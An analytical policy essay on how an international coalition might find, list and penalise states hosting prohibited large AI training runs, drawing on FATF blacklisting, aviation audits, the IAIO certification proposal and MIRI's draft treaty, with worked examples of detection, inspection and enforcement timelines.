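Pollution treaties can tolerate some cheating. Estimates from air-monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan suggest that factories in eastern China released about 7,000 tonnes more of one CFC each year between 2014 and 2017 than a few years earlier. The emissions later fell, and they delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. Similarly, a port inspection scheme that removes 90 percent of dangerous ships prevents most of the accidents.

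A ban on sufficiently dangerous AI training might not work without universal membership. If one model could cause a worldwide catastrophe, a coalition that stopped 99 training runs and missed the hundredth would have failed. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, says of its own proposed treaty that a pause without global coverage cannot fully eliminate the risk. It also warns that reckless states may take the lead if only careful ones stop. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes a more modest claim about its own scheme, in which cloud companies would check large customers and, in some cases, cut them off. It says the scheme's success depends on adoption by many countries, because AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight.

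How much this objection matters depends on how dangerous the prohibited training is. If a haven's model would mainly help criminals commit more fraud, closing nine havens out of ten would do a lot of good. The objection is strongest if the danger is a single system that nobody could control, which is what worries the MIRI team most. Experts disagree about how likely such a system is.

Even in the worst case, the coalition can keep the number of possible defectors small by controlling who gets chips. Suppose each capable host outside the agreement has a 5 percent chance each year of allowing a forbidden run, independently of the others. With 20 such hosts, the chance of at least one run in a year is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent, and the average wait for the first is about 1.6 years. With five hosts, the yearly chance falls to 23 percent and the average wait rises to 4.4 years. Over ten years,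 the chance of at least one run is 92 percent even with five hosts.

Controlling chips therefore provides time, which researchers could use to look for ways to make advanced models safe, and governments could use to install better monitoring and persuade more states to join. But hosting a run also gets easier over time. At the rate of algorithmic progress assumed earlier, a run that needs 40,000 chips today would need only 2,500 in four years, and many more states could host it.

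The MIRI team would respond by restricting research as well as chips. Members would forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach or assist banned research anywhere. Officials could immediately lower the compute limit for up to 30 days unless the treaty's council objected. The team also argues that chips outside the coalition will wear out and become obsolete, but the earlier example of a cut-off haven shows that this would help only slowly.

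Under the MIRI proposal, if listing and trade pressure failed, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling hardware. A credible threat to do this might deter a host that no trade penalty could. It might also start a war, particularly if the host had powerful allies or had been wrongly suspected. The coalition would need much better evidence for these steps than for a listing.

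### When the haven is a major power or has one behind it

The systems that worked on small states have mostly treated large ones differently. In 1996 Russia, one of the world's largest users of the chemicals controlled under the Montreal Protocol, was breaking its commitments under the treaty. The other parties recommended international aid to help it phase them out, while Russia limited its exports. The EU has given yellow cards to Thailand, Taiwan and South Korea but apparently never to China, which has the largest distant-water fishing fleet. India won its exemption from the nuclear suppliers' rules without giving up its weapons.

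In the model, a major power may have a very large L, but q stays low because its trading partners would suffer too. It can also retaliate, and it may value a powerful AI model far more than any rent. Aid worked on Russia partly because Russia had little reason to want CFCs once substitutes existed, whereas a government that thinks advanced AI will decide its military future would not give it up for a grant.

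Listing is therefore unlikely to persuade the United States or China to join. Each would probably limit its training only if it could verify that the other was doing the same, which would require them to negotiate an agreement. So the MIRI team treats both as necessary founding members.

A small haven with a patron leaves more room for bargaining. In the earlier example, the coalition could inflict a loss of $600 million, but the host would give up $850 million by complying. The coalition could close that gap by offering slightly more than $250 million a year in aid or lawful computing. That is a lot for one host, given that the whole ozone fund received $510 million for 1994 to 1996, or $170 million a year. The offer would also encourage other states to threaten to become havens so that the coalition would pay them too.

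Persuading the patron to join would be more effective, because it would reduce S to zero and raise q. Failing that, the coalition could try to penalize protection, for example by refusing chips to any state that passed them on to the haven. This would work on a middle-sized patron that depends on imported chips. If both the United States and China were members, no remaining patron could currently replace their chips in large numbers. If China stayed outside and protected the haven, it could supply both money and hardware, and the coalition would have to resolve the dispute with Beijing.

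## Are blacklists legitimate, and whom do they harm?

A blacklist can change a government's policy and still be unfair to that government or its people. Critics of the FATF complain that a few states write the rules for everyone else, that powerful states escape them, that the lists punish poor states for lacking the means to comply, and that they hurt people who had no part in money laundering. Such complaints can also weaken a campaign, as happened to the OECD's campaign against tax havens when small states accused it of hypocrisy.

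### A few states write the rules

The FATF's 40 members are 38 countries and territories, the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. South Africa is the only African member. None of the 21 countries and territories on the two lists after October 2026 is a member in its own right, though Kuwait belongs to the Gulf council.

Members rarely appeared on earlier lists either. Of the 112 countries and territories that the FATF had publicly named by October 2024, at least five (Argentina, Greece, Iceland, South Africa and Turkey) were members when it listed them. Members make up about 19 percent of the roughly 200 places in the FATF's network, so if they had been listed at the same rate as non-members, they would have accounted for about 21 of the 112. Part of the gap exists because newer members had to show that they broadly met the standards before they could join.

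Tom Keatinge notes in RUSI's *Financial Crime Country Lists in a Fragmenting World Order* that only a fraction of the countries subject to the FATF's standards have any say in creating them. A government that gives in to the FATF can therefore face opposition at home.

The FATF's defenders can answer that its members are subject to the same recommendations and evaluations as non-members. A body in which all 200 jurisdictions voted would represent them better, but it would include governments that profit from lax rules, and it might never agree on a list. The FATF has also given non-members more chances to be heard. In June 2026 the FATF (2026) launched a Global Strategy Group, in which the heads of the regional bodies advise its president, and Jamaica and Nigeria attended the plenary in their own right. Barbados, Namibia and Thailand did so for the first time in October, according to The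 Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats*. Guests can argue against a listing, but members still make the decision.

### Do powerful states escape?

*The FATF as a tool of geopolitical coercion* (2025), an opinion article in South Africa's Daily News, says the FATF's grey list consists mostly of geopolitical adversaries, weak or non-aligned economies and states at war, while the financial centres of the United States, Britain and the EU escape similar scrutiny.

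In *Biases in National AML Risk Assessments* (2021), Charles Littrell, who worked at the Central Bank of The Bahamas, looked for bias in the evaluations that lead to listing. He turned the FATF's ratings of 106 countries and territories into two rankings, with 1 as the best.

| | Rank for technical compliance | Rank for effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 77 | 4 |
| New Zealand | 72 | 6 |
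| Trinidad and Tobago | 7 | 74 |
| Cayman Islands | 4 | 74 |
| Vanuatu | 9 | 102 |

Ratings for effectiveness depend more on the assessors' judgement than ratings for technical compliance do. To find out what predicted the effectiveness rank, Littrell fitted this equation to the 61 places he classed as having a white or Black majority:

effectiveness rank = 49 − 1.62 × log(GDP) − 7.23 × log(GDP per person) + 0.27 × technical rank − 18 × former colony + 20 × small island + 22 × Black majority

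Each of the last three terms is 1 if the description fits and 0 otherwise, and "former colony" means the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. A small island therefore ranks 20 places worse than would be expected from its income, size and laws, and a small island with a Black majority ranks 42 places worse. Littrell found no significant racial difference in technical compliance after allowing for income and the other factors.

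He concedes that fitting so many variables to 61 cases could be called "data torture", and that a racial difference in ratings does not prove racism. The equation also omits how well a country's police and courts work, so some of the 22 places may reflect real weaknesses. The high American rank is harder to defend, given the experiment in which American company-formation firms followed the rules in only 30 percent of cases. The FATF's 2016 evaluation did rate the United States low on the transparency of company ownership, but high ratings in other areas raised its average.

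Littrell also reports that none of the 19 places on the grey list in early 2021 was an FATF member. But that was an unusual moment, because Iceland, a member, had left the list in October 2020, and Turkey, another member, joined it in October 2021.

Morse's research is the best evidence against the claim that Washington uses the list against its adversaries. According to Zerden, she found that at least eighteen official US allies had been on the grey list, along with several other economies close to the United States. FATF procedures limit members to narrow technical objections, so even the United States needs a coalition to change a result. But most of these allies are not major financial centres. Neither the United States nor Britain has ever been on the grey list, so Morse's finding does not rebut the complaint about New York and London.

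Governments lobby over the lists. In 2020 Pakistan reportedly hired lobbyists to win over the Trump administration, while India, an FATF member, pressed for Pakistan to stay on the grey list. Pakistan had largely completed 21 of the 27 items in its plan, but RUSI reports that only Turkey backed its removal.

On 30 October 2026 Reuters reported, in *Japan pushes to remove Myanmar from global financial watchdog's blacklist*, that Japan wanted Myanmar off the FATF's blacklist to make business there easier. Its sources, a senior Japanese official and another person familiar with the matter, said that at least one other major Asian country was also pushing for removal. Japanese companies had stayed in Myanmar after the 2021 coup while other foreign firms left. The attempt failed, as the FATF kept Myanmar on the list and toughened its statement the same day. Because the FATF's discussions are confidential,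 outsiders would find it hard to tell if a quieter attempt had succeeded.

The FATF's 2024 criteria should expose more powerful states to review, because they give priority to members and high-income countries. An early test will be the new evaluation of the United States, which the FATF adopted in October 2026 and planned to publish in December. In RUSI's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024), Keatinge goes further, calling for higher standards for financial centres that continue to handle illicit money.

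### The European Union's disputed list

The EU keeps a list of countries with a high risk of money laundering, separate from its tax blacklist. The money-laundering list originally followed the FATF's lists closely. In February 2019 the European Commission proposed a list based on its own assessments, with 23 countries and territories, including Saudi Arabia, Panama and four American territories. The Saudi government lobbied against the proposal, and the US Treasury complained that the Commission had given the territories only a few days' notice.

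The EU's member states unanimously rejected the Commission's list in March. They said the process had not been transparent and had not respected the listed countries' right to be heard. They may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington and Riyadh, and it is hard to tell how much each motive mattered because the procedural complaint was fair. According to Zerden, Morse treats the episode as evidence of the FATF's unusual legitimacy. The FATF usually gives a country much more warning than the Commission did.

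The EU now generally follows the FATF again, but removals can still cause disputes. The FATF took the United Arab Emirates off its grey list in February 2024. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Gibraltar and United Arab Emirates reassessed for money laundering risks* (2025), the European Parliament blocked the country's removal from the EU list that April, then approved it in July 2025. The EU had opened trade talks with the UAE a few weeks before the approval. The timing is suspicious, but it does not prove that the EU removed the UAE from its list in exchange for the talks.

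Campaigners thought that both bodies had acted too soon. Suliman Baldo, who runs an anti-corruption group focused on Sudan, told the investigative journalism network OCCRP that smuggled African gold sold in Dubai was helping to finance Sudan's civil wars. An AI coalition could face a similar dispute over the UAE, which has much more to offer its trading partners than most possible hosts do.

### Can a poor state comply?

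FATF president Giles Thomson said in October 2026 that 84 percent of the outcomes assessed in the world's least developed countries were rated low for effectiveness, ANI reported. That is an average of about nine of 11 outcomes per country, and six low ratings are enough to refer a country for possible listing. More than a third of these countries have appeared on the grey list, according to IFC Review's *A United Front*.

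The burden of proof makes this worse. FATF's *Mutual Evaluations* explains that the country under assessment must show that its system works. A country without reliable records of investigations or seized assets could therefore get a low rating even if its police were doing reasonable work.

Banks need to know when a country's controls are weak, whatever the cause, because a launderer can exploit an understaffed police force as easily as a corrupt one. The FATF also argues in *Fight illicit finance* that evaluations and grey-listing mobilise resources for countries that need help. If so, some governments get more help only after the list has damaged their reputation.

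The FATF changed its listing criteria in June 2024, according to IFC Review. The FATF explained that October that it would not prioritize reviewing a least developed country unless the country posed a significant risk. If such a country does enter review, it can have two years instead of the usual one to improve before the FATF decides whether to list it. The FATF expected these changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries it listed in the new round of evaluations.

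In October 2026 the plenary also agreed to introduce tailored assessments for low-capacity countries. The Tribune reports that these will prioritize the reforms that most reduce risk. For example, a country whose main problem is smuggled gold might be able to deal with its border posts and gold dealers before it writes detailed rules for cryptocurrency firms. Thomson said the FATF's standards would stay the same. Countries may therefore be able to do the work in a more sensible order, but they would still have to do all of it.

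### From a bank's costs to a family's remittance

The FATF (2025) defines de-risking as financial institutions denying services to customers instead of assessing and managing the risk. This can affect people who have done nothing wrong.

A New York bank earns $60,000 a year from an account that a small bank in a Pacific island state uses to send and receive dollars. Routine checks cost the New York bank $35,000 a year, leaving a profit of $25,000. Then evaluators publish a poor report on the island state. The New York bank's compliance staff start asking more about the island bank's own customers, which raises the cost of the checks to $65,000. The account now loses $5,000 a year, and one mistake could bring a fine of many millions, so the New York bank closes the account.

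The island bank reroutes its payments through two intermediaries, and each charges a fee. The money-transfer company that banks with it passes the fees on to its customers, so a cleaner in Auckland who used to pay $12 to send $200 home now pays $20. Some of her neighbours start sending cash with travellers instead. The police cannot trace that cash, so the checks have made part of the island's money harder to monitor.

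Banks can respond this way even if the FATF never lists the country. The Institute for Financial Integrity reports that financial institutions use evaluation results in their own risk ratings, and may apply stricter checks to clients from countries that do badly, or reject those clients.

### How much of this does listing cause?

Banks have been closing such correspondent accounts around the world. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements reported in 2020 that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about 20 percent between 2011 and 2018, while the value of the payments they handled rose.

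Small and poor countries were hit hardest:

- **Caribbean:** A World Bank survey in 2015 found the Caribbean to be the most severely affected region. The IMF counted at least 16 banks in five Caribbean countries that had lost some or all of their correspondents by May 2016.
- **Pacific:** Australia's assistant treasurer, Stephen Jones, said in 2024 that the region had lost 80 percent of its correspondent relationships for US dollar services between 2011 and 2022.
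- **Africa:** World Bank figures for early 2025 put the average cost of sending $200 to sub-Saharan Africa at nearly $18, compared with a world average of about $13. High prices have other causes too, including weak competition between transfer companies.

Listing cannot explain most of this decline. Samoa and Tonga were not on the grey list during those years, and neither was Belize, one of the worst-hit Caribbean countries, when its banks lost their correspondents. Angola left the list in February 2016, but Deutsche Bank, one of its last major suppliers of dollars, stopped clearing dollar payments for Angolan banks that November.

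Other explanations fit these cases better. Zerden notes that Morse discusses low profits and the heavier regulation that followed the financial crisis, as well as rules against money laundering. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that banks withdrew more from countries with poor governance and weak controls on illicit money. The FATF tends to list the same countries, so these weaknesses can lead to both a listing and the loss of correspondent banks.

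Listing a country could still do serious harm where banks earn little from its accounts. If listing adds $10,000 a year to the cost of checking an account, a bank will keep an account that earns it $500,000 a year but may close one that earns $8,000. Studies that estimate the average effect across countries could easily miss these closures.

The FATF asks governments to protect humanitarian aid, legitimate charities and remittances. In June 2026 it also wrote the UN's humanitarian exemptions into its recommendation on terrorist sanctions. These exemptions permit payments but do not oblige banks to handle them, so a bank that expects to lose money on a charity's account can still close it.

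Governments may also use the FATF's demands against their own citizens. RUSI reports that Pakistan's opposition accused the government of using the process as an excuse for "draconian laws" aimed at its opponents.

### Who would lose access to chips?

Chip suppliers would have even less reason than banks to stay in a small listed country. If a supplier sells $100 billion of AI chips a year, and hospitals, universities and companies in a listed state buy $10 million of them, the supplier could refuse the whole country and lose only 0.01 percent of its sales. It would avoid the cost of checking every buyer and the risk of a penalty if one of them passed its chips to a prohibited data centre. The American rule of November 2026 already gives suppliers a similar reason to avoid secretive data centres.

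A buyer that lost its supplier would also have few alternatives. The world has thousands of banks, but a hospital that needs advanced chips might have three or four possible suppliers, all subject to the same coalition rules. Chip denial is effective against a haven because so few companies supply the chips, and this would also make de-risking worse for everyone else there.

Lawful users would be better off than the island bank's customers in one respect, because they could rent computing power abroad. A university in a listed state could use a data centre in Japan, for example. But cloud companies might refuse to serve it for the same reasons as chip suppliers, and some countries require hospitals to keep patient records within their borders.

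The other objections would also apply to an AI list, though with different force. States with most of the chips would probably write the rules, and most countries have had little part in the main AI initiatives so far. Powerful states could escape listing, and the United States and China have by far the most computing power to misuse. But a poor state would find a compute limit easier to enforce than a law against money laundering, at least if the limit applied only to large data centres, because a 100 MW site is much harder to hide than laundered money.

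### Which safeguards would help?

The coalition could review its own members first, using the same criteria it applies to outsiders. This would weaken the charge of hypocrisy and help defend its penalties under trade law. The consequences of being listed would still be unequal, because suppliers might abandon a small state at once but would be very unlikely to abandon the United States.

Reviewed states should also have a say in setting the criteria. Guests at the FATF can speak but not vote. An AI coalition could give non-members votes on the standards while leaving decisions on individual cases to members. If non-members could vote on those cases too, a haven's friends could protect it, as Japan tried to do for Myanmar.

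Governments that want to comply would benefit most from technical help, especially if it came before they were blacklisted. Training a few inspectors and installing electricity meters would cost very little compared with a $4.4 billion data centre. Accepting help would not prove good faith, though, because a government that wanted to delay could accept years of training and still never inspect the data centre.

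Exemptions for health and research are harder to design, because a chip that analyses medical scans can also train a prohibited model. A small allowance of chips would be safe only if the training limit was high. At the rate used earlier, a hospital with 64 chips would need about 12 years to reach PauseAI's proposed limit of 10^25 FLOP, but only 45 days to reach Bilge's limit of 10^23. Under a strict limit, letting the hospital rent computing time inside the coalition would be safer, since the operator could check what the hospital was running. Experience with banks also suggests that permission alone is not enough. The coalition might have to guarantee suppliers against penalties for serving an approved hospital, or pay one to do it.

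An appeal would protect states from mistakes and from lobbying by their rivals. The FATF has no independent body that can overturn a listing. The United Nations has something close to one, an ombudsperson the Security Council created in 2009 for people and companies on its al-Qaida and Islamic State sanctions list. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless the sanctions committee decides by consensus to keep the name or a member refers the case to the Council.

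An AI coalition could adopt a similar rule, which would stop one hostile member from keeping a state on the list. But a large site could finish a prohibited training run in much less than 60 days, so the coalition would have to keep withholding chips during an appeal. A state that won its appeal would need compensation.

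## How would a listing system for AI havens run?

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed plan for holding states responsible for AI work on their territory. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would examine each state's AI laws and how well the state enforced them. The IAIO would certify the states that met a common standard, and members would restrict trade with the rest.

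### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager and colleagues call this approach jurisdictional certification. The IAIO would judge governments, and each government would regulate its own companies. Under the standard they sketch, a government would have to require licences for any model trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP, any company that uses more than a set amount of compute for training, and any data centre with more than about 1,000 high-end chips. A licensed data centre would have to account for every chip it bought, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers training the most advanced models.

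Members would enforce the certificates through their own trade laws. They would refuse goods if any part of the supply chain used AI from an uncertified state. For example, Japan would turn away a French car if its braking software came from a model trained in an uncertified state, even if France itself was certified. Members would also refuse to export AI chips to uncertified states. The import ban would be harder to defend under trade law and to apply at a border than the export ban.

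The IAIO could also require a state to adopt both bans before certifying it. This is meant to reduce free-riding on enforcement. A member that kept trading with an uncertified state would risk its own certificate, so enforcement would be the default and governments would have to organise to avoid it.

Much of this plan comes from aviation and shipping. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well each state supervises its airlines and publishes the results, but it cannot ground an aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration separately checks countries against ICAO standards and can bar a failing country's airlines from the United States. The International Maritime Organization also audits states, but leaves it to ports to detain or refuse ships. The plan also follows the FATF in checking both a state's laws and their results.

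Trager and colleagues point out that aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. This is weak evidence that a similar system would work for AI, because aircraft also improved and airlines have their own reasons to avoid crashes. A developer looking for a haven has no similar reason to want supervision.

In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major states could start it and use the trade rules to draw in others.

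### Problems the plan leaves open

International inspectors could learn how the best models work and pass this on. Trager and colleagues therefore want national regulators to inspect companies in their own countries, so that the IAIO sees much less. But the IAIO would then depend on information from the government it is judging, which may be protecting the site. Small states could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them, which would save money and make the results easier to believe. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared the agency's work to elevator inspection, because tenants might not trust an inspection done by the owner.

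The plan also acknowledges that the leading AI states have conflicting interests. The nuclear powers all wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, but the leading AI states share no such aim. If a large market left the system, the remaining members would have to stop trading with it or relax their rules, and others might then leave too. The plan also acknowledges that software is harder to control than hardware.

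The plan covers only civilian AI and leaves out systems built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence use. The stated reason is that arms control is slow and should not hold up civilian rules. But a haven could exploit this gap by putting the developer under its defence ministry.

### A treaty that shuts out non-parties

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a stricter model. It accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI far more capable than humans would kill everyone. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require states to report runs above 10^22 FLOP. Parties would also have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into monitored sites.

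Under the draft treaty, parties could normally sell AI chips to one another, with tracking. Sales to non-parties would face a "presumption of denial", as would sales of the machines that make chips. The draft has no exemption for non-parties that meet its limits, so a country that stayed out for political reasons could expect a refusal however strict its own laws were. Under the IAIO plan, by contrast, the test is how a state regulates AI, and the Montreal Protocol let parties exempt non-parties that met its limits.

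The drafters point out that India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that North Korea did so after leaving it. They think a single superintelligence built by a non-party would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so they won't accept even one such exception. A very similar draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), adds that the nuclear treaty limits a threat that already exists, while an AI treaty would have to keep the threat from arising. The argument for shutting out every non-party depends on this disputed view of the danger. If the danger were smaller, the coalition would gain less from denying chips to well-regulated outsiders, and doing so would still cause resentment.

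Like the MIRI team's proposal, the draft treaty allows cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware ("protective actions") as a last resort. The attacker must have credible evidence that the target is trying to build superintelligence, and must publicly state what would make it stop attacking. A party would normally have to try measures such as sanctions first, but the draft waives this requirement in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", which could describe almost any training run already under way. The treaty's parties, but not other states, promise not to treat a proper protective action as aggression.

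### Signs of an undeclared cluster

To see how these rules might work together, suppose a small state has joined an agreement that limits training runs to 10^25 FLOP. It has three declared data centres and wants more. A foreign developer secretly installs 10,000 chips in a former cold-storage warehouse there, where they draw about 10 megawatts, and begins a prohibited training run.

The site is near the limit of what satellites can detect. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. Cooling equipment is the main feature that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings, but a cold store has plenty of it too. Thermal cameras could help find buildings that stay at a steady temperature all day, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that satellites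 are unlikely to show whether a data centre is used for AI.

Sales records could help find hidden chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them, but the facilities it identified held only 15 percent of the total. It looked only for large sites, so a coalition with customs data and intelligence agencies should do better. Koopmanschap and Barten still conclude that finding hidden chips would be the first part of enforcement to fail as the training limit falls.

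The best early evidence may come from people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of verification. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The technical layers need much more research before they could withstand a determined state, but a whistleblower programme could start soon. Builders, chip suppliers, maintenance staff, accountants and the developer's own engineers would all know something about the warehouse. Whether any of them would speak depends on how many there are and how loyal they are.

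One sign is not enough to act on. Suppose the coalition scans 502 buildings, two of which hide clusters, and its satellites flag 90 percent of the real clusters and 2 percent of the other buildings. On average, this gives 1.8 correct alarms and 10 false ones, so 15 percent of the alarms are right. Now suppose the coalition checks the flagged buildings against electricity records, and this check confirms 80 percent of the real clusters and wrongly confirms 5 percent of the rest. An average of 1.44 correct alarms and 0.5 false ones remain, so 74 percent are right. These rates are invented, and the second check helps this much only if its errors are unrelated to the satellites' errors. A cold store might trigger a false alarm in both checks, since it also uses a lot of power.

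### From a question to an inspection

The coalition would first ask the host to explain. Under the draft treaty, a party must acknowledge such a request within 36 hours and answer it within five days. The host might reply that the warehouse stores frozen fish, a claim the coalition could check against customs records.

If the answer were unconvincing, a majority of the treaty's 15-member council could order an inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. In that time the developer could stop the run and wipe the machines, but it could hardly remove 10,000 chips. Inspectors could count the chips, read the electricity meter and interview the staff.

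They might still be unsure what the chips had been doing. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating gradually, from a more intensive investigation to more intrusive checks, such as reading the developer's code. In extreme cases, inspectors could demand that the operator switch the chips off during the investigation. The coalition could also impose part of a penalty, such as cutting the host's chip deliveries by a quarter, so that a government could not profit from a series of violations that were each hard to prove.

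The host might also refuse to let inspectors in. If the coalition needed proof of training before it could act, refusal would be the host's best choice. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement can make refusal itself a breach. A state outside the agreement would break no promise by refusing, but the coalition could still require it to admit inspectors before selling it chips.

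### Is the company or the government responsible?

If the developer deceived the government, the coalition should help the government stop the run and prosecute those involved. Listing makes more sense if the government knew and did nothing. Baker and colleagues propose using reporting duties to tell these cases apart. A data centre operator should notice a violation before its government does, and the government should notice before foreign inspectors do, so a failure to report suggests complicity.

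| Did the operator report the run to its government? | Did the government report it to the coalition? | Who is probably responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The developer |
| Yes | No | The government |
| No | Yes | The developer and the operator |
| No | No | The operator, and perhaps the government |

A government's report should count only if it arrives before the coalition's first question. Otherwise a host could protect a developer for months, hand it over once caught, and still get credit.

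The last row is the hardest, because the government may not have known. Its records would offer some evidence. If the energy ministry had approved a 10 MW connection for a warehouse that previously used 1 MW, or customs had cleared 10,000 chips, officials would have had a reason to look. If the records didn't settle it, the coalition might have to judge the government by what it did next. A government that cut the power the same day would have a good case against being listed.

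### Listing, reform and removal

Suppose the government knew about the run and refuses to stop it. The coalition lists the state or withdraws its certificate, and stops chip deliveries. If nothing changes, members could stop supplying spare parts and cloud services after three months, and stop buying AI services from the host after six. Announcing these dates in advance would give the operators of the host's three lawful data centres time to lobby the government before they lost customers.

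The host would leave the list by completing an action plan. The plan might require it to license data centres, keep a register of chips, make the electricity company report large new connections, and hire inspectors. A small state could finish sooner if the IAIO did the monitoring. In a precedent from aviation, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States helped train Kyrgyzstan's staff after ICAO audited the country in 2016, and it resolved a significant safety concern.

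The coalition would then check that the reforms worked. The draft treaty requires parties to update their chip registers every 90 days and to keep counting broken chips until inspectors certify that they have been destroyed. If inspectors found that two registers in a row matched the chips on site, they would have about six months of evidence that the state was keeping accurate records, and the coalition could take it off the list.

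### How long would it take?

The table compares a cycle at the FATF's pace with a faster emergency track. The 18 months before listing and the 34 months on the list reflect recent FATF cases. The emergency track uses the draft treaty's five days for an explanation and one day for access. The other durations are assumptions.

| Step | FATF-style cycle | Emergency track |
|---|---|---|
| Check the first signs | 2 months | 7 days |
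| Get an explanation from the host | 1 month | 5 days |
| Vote on an inspection and get access | 1 month | 2 days |
| Inspect the site and report | 1 month | 3 days |
| Decide who is responsible | 1 month | After chip deliveries stop |
| List the state or suspend chip deliveries | 18 months | Same day |
| **Time until the penalty** | **24 months** | **17 days** |
| Reform, verification and removal | 34 months | Much the same |

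The FATF-style cycle would take 58 months, much longer than a training run. Epoch AI's central estimate is that runs longer than 8.6 months do not make economic sense, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months, because chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a developer would do better to wait and start later. It also estimates that training time for the largest language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, and it expects the largest runs to reach the 8.6-month limit around 2027.

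A developer could therefore finish two runs of 8.6 months, and most of a third, before the host was listed. The FATF's nomination route, which skips the one-year observation period, would bring listing forward to month 12. That is still more than three months after the first run would end, so better laws in the host could prevent only later runs.

The emergency track would act on day 17. By then, at the rate used earlier, the 10,000 chips would have done about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the agreement's limit of 10^25, which they would reach on day 29. The run would have passed the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 on day three, before the host had answered the first question. But only 6.5 percent of an 8.6-month run would be complete by day 17, so stopping it then would prevent most of the training.

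This assumes that the coalition notices the warehouse on the day the run begins. If it took six months to notice, the run would be about three-quarters finished by the time the coalition acted. The coalition might also notice before the run begins. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) explains that companies first use a great deal of compute on experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. If the developer did all this work in the warehouse, the site would be busy for many months before the final run. But a careful developer would do the experiments lawfully elsewhere and use the haven only for the final run.

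### What would an emergency track need?

ICAO's aviation audits are slow, but governments can restrict flights without waiting for one. When a Russian airliner crashed in Egypt's Sinai desert in 2015, Britain stopped flights to and from Sharm el Sheikh airport within days and did not lift the ban until 2019. An AI coalition could likewise suspend chip deliveries quickly and decide later whether to list the state.

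For that to work, the coalition would have to agree in advance on triggers, such as a missed deadline for an explanation, a refused inspection, or a set number of chips missing from the register. A trigger would start the suspension automatically, and members would have to vote to stop it. The UN Security Council used a similar rule for the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Any state still participating in the deal could start a 30-day countdown, after which UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany started the countdown in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. But Russia and China refused to recognise them, so an automatic penalty may still fail to bind the states that matter most.

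The suspension should be provisional. It could lapse after 30 days unless a review panel confirmed it. The draft treaty lets officials change compute limits for the same period without the council's approval. The panel could exclude members from the accusing state and rule within 14 days. It would need less evidence to continue a suspension than to list a country, because a short suspension does less harm.

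The agreement should also oblige the host to cut power to the chips in the warehouse during the review, because withholding deliveries would not switch them off. At the long-contract price used earlier, a lawful 10 MW site earns about $97 million a year, so a mistaken 14-day pause would cost its operator about $4 million in revenue. The coalition could afford to repay that, and promising to do so would give an innocent government less reason to resist.

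The host in this example would probably comply, because it wants more chips for its three lawful data centres. A host with no other AI industry could ignore the suspension and let the run finish. The coalition would then have to consider force or rely on wider penalties, which might take effect too late.

The coalition would have a better chance of avoiding that choice if it acted when the chips went missing instead of waiting for signs of training. If registers were updated every 90 days, it could learn within about three months that 10,000 chips had disappeared, perhaps while the developer was still installing them. Like location checks, registers would miss smuggled or Chinese-made chips that were never registered.
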